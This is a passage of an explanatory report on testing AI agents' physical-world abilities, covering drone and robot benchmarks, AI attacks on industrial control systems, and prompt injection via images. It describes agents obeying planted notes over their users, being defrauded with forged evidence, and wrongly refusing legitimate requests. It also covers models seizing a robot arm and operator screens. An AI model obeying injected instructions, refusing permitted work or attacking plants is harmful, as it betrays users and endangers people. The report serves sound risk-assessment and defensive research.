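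*PhysAI-Bench* (Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions in drone missions without showing the model any images. It contains 10,178 multiple-choice questions built from AI-generated conversations about such missions. Each question describes the situation just before a decision, including the mission so far, sensor readings, messages from other agents and the state of the radio network. The model then picks the next action.

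GPT-5.3 scored highest of 29 models, answering 52.00% of 500 held-out questions correctly, followed by GPT-5.2 with 49.40%. These scores measure whether a model can weigh a mission's goals against its constraints once someone has described the situation, not whether it could have noticed a power line in the video. Each question ends with one choice, so the model also cannot turn the drone for a better look.

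The conversations come from *α³-Bench*, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. It tests whole missions, but as dialogues in which the agent calls tools and coordinates with other agents over a network of varying quality. Ferrag and colleagues explain that a mission score can hide a bad decision that the agent later corrected, or a good one that a network fault ruined. Separate questions avoid that problem, but the agent's choices then have no consequences.

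Tests like these are useful for security because an agent that commands drones through messages must handle lost data and conflicting reports. But the agent receives only text, as it would in a terminal-based hacking test. If a safety report cites a drone benchmark as evidence about physical ability, readers should check whether the model received video or text descriptions of it.

### One model, many robot bodies

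Embody, a suite of robot tests from Anthropic, varies the control interface most widely. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, published the results in July. They tested twelve models on simple balancing problems, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm, mostly in simulation. Depending on the test, a model could control the robot in up to four ways:

- It could set the forces or movements directly, one step at a time.
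- It could write a control program in Python.
- It could train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves through trial and error.
- It could supervise a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that already knows how to walk or handle objects.

The composite score, an average over most of the suite on a normalized scale, ranges from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models usually scored higher. However, the composite combines very different results, and a model's rank can change with the interface. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly on a new pinball-like game when it worked the flippers directly or wrote a program for them, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller for the game.

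Results for the four-legged robot were similarly split. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote programs that balanced it about as well as the best Claude models' programs did, but they did far worse than those models when they commanded the motors directly. No model could raise the humanoid from a collapsed position through any interface tested. Berman and colleagues report that current models need a pretrained controller to make any progress with a humanoid.

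For the arm, the researchers used 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, the model receives pictures of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then sends a command of seven numbers. Models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts, with Mythos Preview highest at 11 successes in 200. Models often reached or touched the right object before failing, so the low completion rates don't reflect some of the progress between generations.

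Every model succeeded substantially more often when it could supervise MolmoAct, a pretrained controller that turns pictures and an instruction into arm movements. The model could accept, change or replace each proposed movement. With this setup, even older models completed a meaningful share of the tasks.

Most of that ability came from MolmoAct, though. MolmoAct did better alone than under any model's supervision, and Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than two older Claude models because it overrode good suggestions too often. The post describes the remaining gap as substantial in one place and as mostly closed in another. Supervision helped more on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone, where only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The combined system's score is the important one for a risk assessment, because an intruder could use both models together,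 but any claim about the supervising model's own skill needs the comparison with MolmoAct alone.

Small aids also changed the results. One let the model move a red cross over the gripper's camera picture and ask what object was under it and how far away. This raised Mythos Preview's success under direct control from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. For the walking robot, a compass heading in degrees helped every model configuration, and overall it helped more than depth maps or extra camera views. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly needed better orientation rather than more pictures.

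The researchers also tried the opposite change, replacing each picture with a text description written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the text, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. An evaluator who converts pictures into text could therefore overstate what an older model can do and understate what a newer one can, even though the task is the same.

### On a real robot dog

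The physical tests used a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. A pretrained controller handled the walking, so the models only had to choose the direction and speed. The models could turn the robot until they saw a table marked with a large blue X and then walk it toward the table, but many stopped it too far away. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at speed toward the door until someone stopped it. Every model failed to complete a lap of the office corridors, whatever help it received, mostly because it missed an opening or lost track of where it was.

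In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a cross in the centre of its camera picture to help it judge direction. It identified a small bin to the left of the cross, concluded that the way was clear, and walked the robot into it. The model recognised the bin but misjudged its position relative to the robot. Fable 5's drone failed similarly at the wall, although there the model's software was steering.

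These trials were informal and too few to give success rates, but they are a reason to be less optimistic than Anthropic was after Project Fetch, an earlier experiment in which a robot dog had to retrieve a beach ball. Anthropic's report on the project's second phase says that models are on track to use off-the-shelf robots almost as easily as coding agents use software tools. That is plausible when a robot's built-in controller handles walking and the model has to write code or give simple commands. But navigating an ordinary office was still too hard for the models that Berman and colleagues tried.

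### Eighty-three commands a second

Balancing a legged robot by direct motor control takes about one command every 12 milliseconds. According to Berman and colleagues, current models take 2.5 to 5 seconds to send one command without extended reasoning, and in that time the robot would need about 200 to 400. With high reasoning settings, a typical reply takes 15 to 60 seconds, and the robot would need about 1,200 to 5,000.

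A humanoid robot that starts to tip over hits the floor within a second or two, before the model's first reply arrives. Without some adjustment, every model would fail because it replied too slowly, and the test would not measure how well it understands balance. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model prepared each reply.

The paused scores estimate what the models could do if they replied fast enough. They provide little evidence of what today's models can do when directly controlling a real robot, which they have almost no ability to balance. The paused scores also don't penalize slow replies. In a paused simulator, a model can consider each movement for a minute without penalty, while in DroneCATS an extra two seconds per reply is enough to let a target get away.

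Faster hardware may close some of the gap, as the researchers expect, but at present faster models are often less capable. In DroneCATS, the fastest models were small and failed almost every run until Park and colleagues trained one of them to fly. Forecasting from paused scores means assuming that a future model will be as capable as the current ones and hundreds of times faster.

The arm tests ran in real time because an arm fixed to a table can wait safely for its next command, so pausing does not explain the 0 to 5.5% success rates. The models failed mainly because of poor positioning and grasping.

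The timing gap can also be avoided without a faster model, because a Python program or a trained controller can react within milliseconds without waiting for the language model. Programs written by three Claude models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. Drone-Bench also avoids the gap because the model writes its software before the flight. The gap therefore rules out some control interfaces but hardly affects others.

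Time matters much less in terminal-based cyber evaluations. Files stay where they are while the model thinks, and a server will usually still be available a minute later. GPT-6.2 Astra could take many hours over AISI's hardest range because no security team was responding to it. A high score in such a test is no evidence that a model could react quickly enough to control a moving machine or deal with a security guard who has just arrived.

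### What a hacking score leaves open

Claude Opus 4.6's results in hacking and robot-arm tests did not predict how well it would control a drone. It got much further than older models in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and in Embody, only Mythos Preview completed more arm tasks under direct control. Yet on MissionBench, which tests drone control, it succeeded in only 3.3% of missions, while Gemma-4-31B, a model anyone can download, succeeded in 26.7%.

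A model's score through one interface is an upper limit on its ability through another only if the first interface lets it do everything the second does, at least as well. None of these pairs meets that condition. An agent with only a shell can't see a corridor through a camera, and an agent limited to eight drone movements can't write a program that tracks a person. Even within robotics, a model that had a 5.5% success rate in direct arm control reached 32% on a subset of the tasks with one pointing aid, so the first score would have been a poor upper limit on its ability.

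Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. A model may be excellent at directing other agents but poor at piloting a robot itself, so an impressive robot demonstration does not establish that the model could take over a machine without a suitable controller. A strong hacking score is even weaker evidence of that ability, because it may show that the model could get access to a robot's software but not whether it could then steer the robot through a doorway.

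For many real machines, the most relevant interface is probably one of the easier ones. Berman and colleagues note that pretrained walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. Such a controller can accept simple speed and direction commands, which an agent could send from a program it wrote in a shell. The usual hacking tests are therefore limited less by the command line than by the lack of a task with a robot in it and a camera picture for the agent to work from.

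Evaluators who want to know how much harm a model could do with a machine should therefore test it with the best controller an attacker could plausibly obtain. Berman and colleagues warn that testing the model alone will tend to understate the risk. The published result should also specify the interface and whether the test ran in real time. If the model is open, an attacker could retrain it as well as change its harness. In the DroneCATS training experiment, Cosmos3-Edge-2B failed every simulated run in its original form, but after training it could follow a moving target with a real drone.

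## Physical equipment reached over a network

An agent with a shell can start, stop or change the speed of a pump by sending it a message over a network. A robot walking through an office needs a camera to find its way, but the agent can control the pump without seeing anything. This is the best argument that terminal-based tests already cover much of the physical risk from AI agents.

Attackers already cause damage through equipment they reach over a network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that attacks over about six months in 2026 disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

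### How a plant takes commands

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) in an office. Its basic unit is the programmable logic controller, a small, sturdy computer wired to sensors and motors. In a waterworks, a controller might read a tank's water level several times a second and switch on a pump whenever the level falls below a stored value, such as 2 metres.

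Supervisory software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from many controllers and passes commands back to them. Operators monitor the process on screens that typically show a drawing of the tank with its current level beside it. Engineers use separate workstations to change the controllers' programs.

Suppose an engineer in another city changes the stored value from 2 metres to 3. The tank fills by another metre, although she never sees it or times the pump herself. In robotics, the stored value would be called a high-level control interface. The controller handles the fast timing, so it hardly matters that a language model takes several seconds to reply. An agent in a shell is therefore much better placed to run a pump than to balance a four-legged robot.

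### Three meanings of "physical"

When people call a cyber test physical, they can mean three separate things:

- **Machine target:** the agent breaks into or commands a device, such as a controller, a phone or a robot.
- **Physical consequence:** something outside the computers changes, such as the level in a tank or the position of an arm.
- **Perception of a place:** the agent has to take in its surroundings, through a camera, a photograph or a plan, in order to succeed.

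A task can involve a machine target, a physical consequence or the perception of a place without involving the other two. Stealing messages from a phone involves a machine target but has no physical consequence. Disabling the office software that schedules a factory's deliveries can stop production, even though the target is an ordinary server. An agent that checks a floor plan for unguarded doors has to perceive a place but doesn't interact with any device. A good score on a test with a machine target is therefore no evidence that the agent can perceive a place.

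### AISI's industrial range

Alongside its corporate ranges, the AI Security Institute built a range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It tested the same seven models on this range as on The Last Ones, with the same budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run completed three.

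In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the range's IT sections.

In any test that chains its steps, failing an early step hides how well the agent would do on later ones. An agent that can't get through the office network on an industrial range never reaches the controllers, so a low score can reflect a lack of ordinary hacking skill, however good the agent is with controllers. AISI could test skill with controllers separately by starting some runs at the industrial section, with the access that the earlier steps would have provided.

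A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* confirms that this was the seven-step range. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the improvement is clear, because no earlier model in AISI's study had got past the third step.

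The posts AISI lists up to 26 October 2026 announce no newer result on an industrial range. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, copies a research firm's network and doesn't fill this gap.

Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower under easy conditions. The attack began with access to the network, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders. The ranges are also simulated networks. A completed run is good evidence that a model can work through industrial software from a shell, but weaker evidence of how a real plant would respond.

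### Booz Allen's test factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, has tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that represents a manufacturing plant. It published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. The laboratory has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including controllers, operator screens, a SCADA platform, sensors, a motor and a robotic arm. Its network has separate corporate, intermediate and production zones, as in many factories.

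InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on The Register, says Booz Allen used two frontier models from leading developers and declined to name them. The firm's operators gave the models general directions and the network's boundaries, but no source code, technical documents or advice about industrial systems. The models needed human approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

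The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another scenario, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it, all within minutes.

The arm result supports the case for terminal-based tests particularly well. According to InfoCom, the model worked out the arm's protected zones and limits of movement before it made a controlled movement. An arm's software can store this spatial information as numbers, so the model may not have needed a picture of the laboratory.

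The result is consistent with the poor scores in Anthropic's robot-arm tests, where models worked directly from camera images. Moving an arm within known limits takes far less knowledge of the surroundings than putting a plate on a stove. A crude movement may be enough for an attacker who wants to interrupt production or damage something.

The models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Help Net Security says the main change is speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort. AFCEA, an association for defence communications, provides some support for this from the defenders' side. It reports that a system built by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Anthropic took hours instead of weeks to recreate a known attack for training defenders. A person first had to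 describe the attack to the system in writing.

There is less evidence from real intrusions. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos described an intruder who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any controls. The case supports the claim that AI can speed up finding a target and planning an attack, but it doesn't show that AI has run a plant for an attacker.

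The laboratory's firewalls, division into zones and security software on individual machines also slowed the models or blocked some actions, although the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In another run, a local-control setting on a motor prevented the model from starting it remotely. If such a setting is a physical switch on the machine, an attacker cannot change it over the network and would need a person or a robot on site.

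### What the factory result leaves open

Help Net Security reports that the models met all eight objectives but does not give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a success rate. If a model attempted each scenario once and succeeded every time, its average success rate is probably at least 69%, since a lower rate would produce eight successes less than 5% of the time. If it had up to five attempts at each scenario, a model that succeeded on only 39% of attempts would have about an even chance of meeting all eight objectives.

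Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, but a list of objectives met would count the range as done. The number of attempts matters because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on web vulnerabilities and company-style networks, found that results varied widely between runs. It would also help to know whether each of the two models in the laboratory met all eight objectives, or whether they met all eight only between them.

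The scenarios may not form a complete attack either. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes the 16-minute run and the arm movement as separate scenarios. A model that can do each part might fail to do both in one run, just as Claude Fable 5 could pass most of the drone sub-tasks but not fly the drone through an office.

Human approval was a sensible precaution around moving machinery, but it makes the models' independence harder to judge. A person who approves a movement can first check that nobody is standing next to the arm. The model then doesn't have to perceive this itself, just as it doesn't have to interpret a photograph that a tester has described in text. Approval may also give the model evidence that its plan is sound. Booz Allen could make this help easier to measure by publishing how many requests its staff rejected and what the models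 did next. The 16-minute figure would also be easier to interpret if Booz Allen said whether it includes time spent waiting for approval.

Active defenders would change the test more than any of this. A security team could notice the intrusion, disconnect the supervisory software or send someone to stand by the motor. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents that faced defences left warning signals that a team could notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include environments with active defenders, and such environments exist for industrial systems. In a 2026 exercise, SANS, a security training organisation, supplied 69 physical industrial control devices for a simulated power grid that teams of people had to defend. The teams' networks were connected, so the failure of one team's generator caused shortages for its neighbours. An AI attacker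 in a similar exercise would face both real controllers and people trying to stop it.

Interpreting the factory result also requires knowing whether the models had their developers' authorisation to carry out attacks. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, a separate ranking of models by cyber ability, marks those that refuse to attack without it. If the factory models had it, the result shows what they can do but overstates what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

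Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this subject. It advertises more than 500 completed security assessments of industrial systems in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a range of products the firm sells to defend against AI-assisted attacks, and the firm promoted another product, Guile, alongside its September threat report. It is also a partner of OpenAI, which develops the kind of models Booz Allen tests.

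This is a reason to want the findings independently repeated, but not to dismiss them, because Booz Allen also publishes results that make AI look less threatening. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the September report found that nine frontier models all scored zero at attacking a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, although they did almost perfectly on a planted one. That failure is compatible with the findings, since a model that would never find a new flaw can still get into a factory full of default passwords.

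### Phones, routers and robots as targets

*FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from Irregular, the outside evaluator that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, uses targets that are much harder to attack than devices with default passwords. It tests models on current phones, routers, databases and online services, with their normal protections left on where the test set-up supports them. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look.

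Each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration. For a phone, the objective might be to read the owner's messages, and the configuration sets the access, tools and time the model starts with. The model can use any method. A hidden flag becomes available only if the model achieves the objective, so the checker works much like the one for note.txt, although the target is a real phone in a rack.

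Because the challenges have no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard one is or whether it can be solved. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing what the models achieved. It also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web page normally can't find out which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs one with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the barrier, even if it never reaches the flag. These markers make low scores more informative than they are on a pass-or-fail test like HackWorld, which has a floor effect.

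Irregular reports early results in which models solved some of the benchmark's challenges, made verifiable progress on others and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. One model combined several new vulnerabilities to reach private information on a phone. Irregular also describes clear improvements between generations of models, but it leaves the detailed results for a later report, so the models can't be ranked from its announcement.

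Because real systems change, a score is valid only for one version of the benchmark at one point in time. A flaw that one model discovers in June may be public by September, when another model can look it up. Irregular therefore warns against comparing runs from different dates, even on the same version.

The evaluation uses a real phone but doesn't test whether the model can perceive a physical place. In some challenges, the configuration puts the attacker near the device or on the same network from the start, so the model doesn't have to find the building, recognise the owner or get within radio range. Irregular intends to add embedded systems and peripheral hardware, where the weakness could lie in a sensor or a radio, and those tasks may make the surroundings part of the test.

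CAIBench, a collection of cyber benchmarks from October 2025, includes robots as targets. Agents had a 22% success rate on its robot tasks, which measure whether an agent can break into a robot, not whether it can drive one. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from about six months before any model finished one of AISI's ranges.

Results in industrial contests from the same period appear to have depended heavily on the task. Alias Robotics reports in *Dragos OT CTF 2025* that its agent placed in the top ten against human experts in a CTF contest covering industrial protocols, operator screens and controllers from several manufacturers. The company has an interest in its agent's success, and a high place in a contest doesn't show how the agent would do against a working plant.

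### Which meaning each test covers

The table shows how the three meanings apply to these tests and to DroneCATS, in which a model must use camera images to fly a drone to a target.

| Test | Machine target | Physical consequence | Perception of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Simulated | Simulated at most | No |
| Booz Allen's test factory | Yes | Yes, after human approval | Not established |
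| FrontierCyber's phones and routers | Yes | No, mainly access to data and control of the device | No |
| CAIBench's robot tasks | Yes | Not established by the score | No |
| DroneCATS | No, the model already has control | Yes, mostly in simulation | Yes |

The first two columns of results show that a shell agent can attack a device and cause a physical effect, and that evaluators can test both abilities without giving the agent a camera. The argument for terminal-based tests is therefore strong for networked equipment, provided the tests include such equipment. A benchmark of web servers and compiled programs doesn't measure skill with controllers, even though an agent can reach all of them from a shell.

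The argument is weaker when the network holds too little information about the plant. A controller may store a reading as a number at an address, without recording whether it is an oven's temperature or a fan's speed. The operator's screen often labels the reading, but the label may be part of a drawing. Engineering documents can also help if the agent can find and read them. The agent cannot learn from the readings that a ladder is leaning against the robot arm unless a sensor can detect it.

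How much these gaps matter depends on the attacker's aim. An intruder who only wants to stop production may not care what each motor does, but one who wants a particular effect, such as spoiling a single batch without anyone noticing, has to know which machine matters and what normal operation looks like. A test that counts any movement as success therefore provides little evidence about an agent's ability to carry out precise sabotage.

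### Checking a physical effect from text

One episode in Booz Allen's laboratory shows why it can be hard for an agent to tell whether it has had an effect. A model tried to change what the control room's operators saw, but it edited a version of the operator screen that the control room wasn't using, so the displays stayed the same. The model then examined the active connections, identified the version in use and revised its change, which took over the control room's screens.

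The recovery is impressive because the first attempt may have produced no error message. In an earlier simulation of an attack on critical infrastructure, Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4 switch methods after one of its tools failed, but in that case the model received a report of the failure. By contrast, when a model edits the wrong screen, the software can save the change and confirm it even though nothing happens in the control room.

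Help Net Security writes that the model saw that the displays hadn't changed. This could mean that it received a screenshot, read the live screen's contents as text or was told by a member of staff. If it received a screenshot, the episode was partly a test of vision. If it read text, the episode supports the case for testing through a shell. If a member of staff reported the failure, the model made the repair but didn't notice the problem itself.

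A simple calculation shows when a text report is enough. Let w be the probability that a change works, and f the probability that the agent gets a report of success even though the change has failed. If a working change always produces a report of success, then

P(change worked | report of success) = w / (w + (1 − w) · f)

Suppose w is 0.8. If the report only confirms that the software saved a file, it looks the same whether or not the right screen changed, so f is 1 and the probability stays at 0.8. If the report comes from a source that rarely indicates success by mistake, with f at 0.05, the probability rises to almost 0.99.

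The controller's record of the command is a poor check on whether a pump has started, because it may read "on" even if the motor has burnt out. A flow meter in the pipe is much better, and its reading is also text. An agent therefore doesn't need to see the pump, but it needs a measurement that would differ if the pump hadn't started. Checking more sources doesn't help if they all repeat the same stored value, as the supervisory software and several operator screens might.

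*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that falsified sensor readings can cause an industrial system to adjust itself in ways that damage the equipment or its products. Such readings would also mislead an agent that relied on them, whether it was attacking or defending the plant.

Booz Allen's model found that one SCADA gateway had open, authorised connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified. It concluded that an attacker could send commands while showing the operators false readings. Eurasia Review notes that this was an inference and that the test didn't show a real operator being deceived. Taking over a whole screen is easier to verify than a slightly wrong temperature, but also easier for operators to notice. To test deception properly, evaluators would have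 to put people in front of the screens and record whether they noticed the false values.

*The Factory Is Still Running* recommends that manufacturers measure production independently of the control system. Evaluators need independent measurements too, because a checker that reads the same controller as the agent can be wrong in the same way. A separate sensor on the motor or a camera pointed at the arm, out of the agent's reach, would record what moved. The agent could still work entirely from text, and evaluators could compare its final report with that record to see how often it was wrong about its effect on the equipment.

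## Attacks that reach an agent through what it sees

The tests described so far measure what an agent can do to a target. Attackers can also target the agent itself, and if it processes images, they can reach it by putting something in front of its camera or into a document it opens.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that an agent reads for another purpose, such as a web page or an email. If the attack works, the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one input and cannot reliably tell which text it should obey.

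A camera adds a route for such attacks, because a note on a wall can reach the agent without passing through any file or network. A text-only harness can't deliver the note, so the attack never succeeds in the test, even if the model is highly vulnerable to it. Testers can type the note's words into a file, but that measures resistance to text, which may be higher or lower than resistance to the same words in a picture. Leaving out visual attacks also affects estimates of what an attacker's agent could do, since a building's owner could in principle put up a sign that misdirects an intruder's robot.

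### Printed notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. For each of three layouts, they placed 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, one at a time, just below the baskets, which gave 63 images. Three models received each image with one of three versions of the operator's command and replied with a plan that named an object and a basket. An attack succeeded if the plan matched the note's aim.

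The table shows success rates by type of note, averaged over the three commands.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim of authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The greeting never redirected a plan, so the effect comes from what the notes said. The rates are less precise than one would expect from 1,800 attack trials per model, because each model saw only 180 combinations of note, command and layout. Each combination ran ten times at a setting that makes replies nearly repeatable, so the repeats add little information.

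Notes with a new sorting rule misled the agent only when the operator's command also contained a rule. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. A more detailed command can therefore make an agent easier to mislead, though an operator would probably expect the opposite.

The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, and Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. But the reply format put the explanation after the choice, so the model may have made it up afterwards to justify the choice. Researchers suspected the same of models that explained their answers about where a photograph was taken.

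Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the roughly 1,710 failed attacks on it, or about 345 times, and obeyed it in 90 successful attacks. It therefore obeyed about a fifth of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These figures contradict the paper's claim that Qwen obeyed every note it mentioned and resisted the others only by not attending to them. Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting notes as well as less likely to mention them.

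The models only produced plans, and no robot moved. The researchers also didn't test the same words as text input. The study shows that words on a piece of paper can redirect these 2024 and 2025 models, but it is unknown how much risk the visual route adds.

### Signs that an agent should obey

Two of the five notes that claimed authority were written as safety notices. A robot should obey a genuine safety notice, so a model that ignores all writing in its surroundings isn't necessarily safe.

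Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested helpful and misleading signs together. A helpful sign might warn that an appliance is out of use, while a misleading one might draw the agent away from its task. The main evaluation used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household tasks for a robot. The seven models, none newer than 2025, read the signs well, but their rate of acting on them was often below 10%. Models with better spatial perception were more sensitive to signs, but they followed misleading ones more readily than helpful ones.

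These scores are also based on the agent's plans, and a sign counted as successful if the plan matched the sign's goal more closely than the user's. The scores therefore don't measure how dangerous a plan would have been if carried out. Chang and colleagues report that the weaknesses carried over to a physical system.

### Forged evidence for a personal assistant

An image can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. A forged invoice, for example, may make a fraudulent request look genuine. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of deception with 608 tasks in Chinese and English, based on real fraud cases. The agent answers messages for a user and can check claims, make payments and handle personal data in 50 simulated applications. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, plays the fraudster. It adapts to the agent's replies and can send forged images, documents,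 videos, websites and apps.

Here the agents did act, but only in a simulation. An attack counts as successful only if the record of the agent's actions shows that money was lost or sensitive information was disclosed. He and colleagues also gave each model 84 legitimate requests. In the table, a wrong refusal means that the agent refused a request after its checks had confirmed it.

| Model | Loss or disclosure | Legitimate requests completed | Wrong refusals |
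|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.3% | 22.6% | 51.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 24.2% | 59.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 29.9% | 66.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

The three models that resisted fraud best completed less than a third of the legitimate requests, so part of their resistance may be a general reluctance to act. But reluctance doesn't guarantee safety, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed only a quarter of the legitimate requests and still fell for the most attacks.

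The study comes closer than the printed-note study to isolating the effect of pictures. The researchers ran 86 of the harder tasks on all seven models, once with the forged content and once without it. Attacks succeeded in 176 of 602 runs with the content (29.2%) and 120 of 602 without it (19.9%). The agents also checked more of the fraudster's claims when they had the content, but checking didn't protect them if the evidence also came from the fraudster.

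The gap of 9.3 percentage points can't be attributed to visual input alone, because removing the content also removed the fake websites and apps, which left the agent no fake app to pay through. A matched text version would have kept the websites and apps and replaced only the pictures and videos with descriptions. The added risk of the visual route is therefore unknown here too.

The size of the gap may not hold for the whole benchmark either. In the main experiment, which included the forged content, the same models fell for 19.9% of all 152 tasks at this difficulty level. For the 86 tasks, supposedly a random selection from those 152, the rate with forged content was 29.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the 86 tasks may have been unusually easy to exploit. The comparison with and without forged content is still valid for those tasks.

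### What RedPhys lets testers vary

The printed-note study and Multimodal-SEA each use one kind of task and one kind of attack. RedPhys is a platform for combining different tasks and attacks. According to *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), testers can change the task, the attack, the defence, or the model or agent under test while keeping everything else the same. They can also test ordinary disturbances, such as a tilted or darker picture, without an attacker.

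The platform's benchmark has 832 cases in seven areas, including driving and robot manipulation. Each case consists of an image, a question and a correct answer. The researchers ran 12 attacks on 13 models and counted an attack as successful if the model answered wrongly. The models did not control any machine, and the researchers applied the attacks digitally instead of printing and photographing them. In the driving and manipulation cases, annotators judged that only about half of the answers the attacks aimed for would be unsafe if a machine carried them out.

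The models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly with no attack, so the published success rates should be compared with that baseline. Misleading instructions raised the error rate to 49.4% when placed in an additional image and to 64.8% when placed in the text prompt. An attack that altered only small regions of the picture, as a printed sticker might, had almost no effect, with an error rate of 33.0%.

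The two kinds of instruction differ in more than whether they use text or images. The text attack assumes that the attacker can write in the user's own prompt, which gives the words more authority than they would have in a document or on a sign. The two attacks also use different wording. RedPhys could support a fair comparison of text with images if testers gave both attacks the same wording and access.

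Lou and colleagues also gave eight models tools for zooming in on the picture and rotating it. Depending on the model, the tools lowered the average success rate of visual attacks by up to 5.7 percentage points or raised it by up to 5.0. Inspecting the picture more closely can help an agent correct a mistake, but it can also expose the agent to more of the attacker's content.

### The same words as text and as a picture

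Two studies of documents compare the same instructions as text and as images, and both find that models usually obey them less often as images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with planted instructions in both forms. In one benchmark, agents used tools in simulated banking, travel and office systems, so the attacks could lead to actions. The attack success rate fell from 83.1% with text to 41.5% with images for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. None of the ten models was more vulnerable to images than to text, though some already resisted almost every text attack.

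Zhang and colleagues think the gap exists because developers train models to follow instructions mostly with text, and use images mainly as something to describe. Their experiments support this explanation, since the gap was largely absent in models that had not yet had instruction training and shrank after training on harmless instructions in images. If developers train more agents to take directions from screens, the gap could also shrink in future models.

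The second study, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found a larger exception. It tested six models on questions about 191 documents, each with a planted command, and measured only the models' answers. When the command was to add a line to the answer, GPT-5-nano followed it in 78% of cases if the document was supplied as text and never if it was supplied as images. But when the command was to replace the whole answer, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, followed it in 98.7% of cases with text and 78.0% with images.

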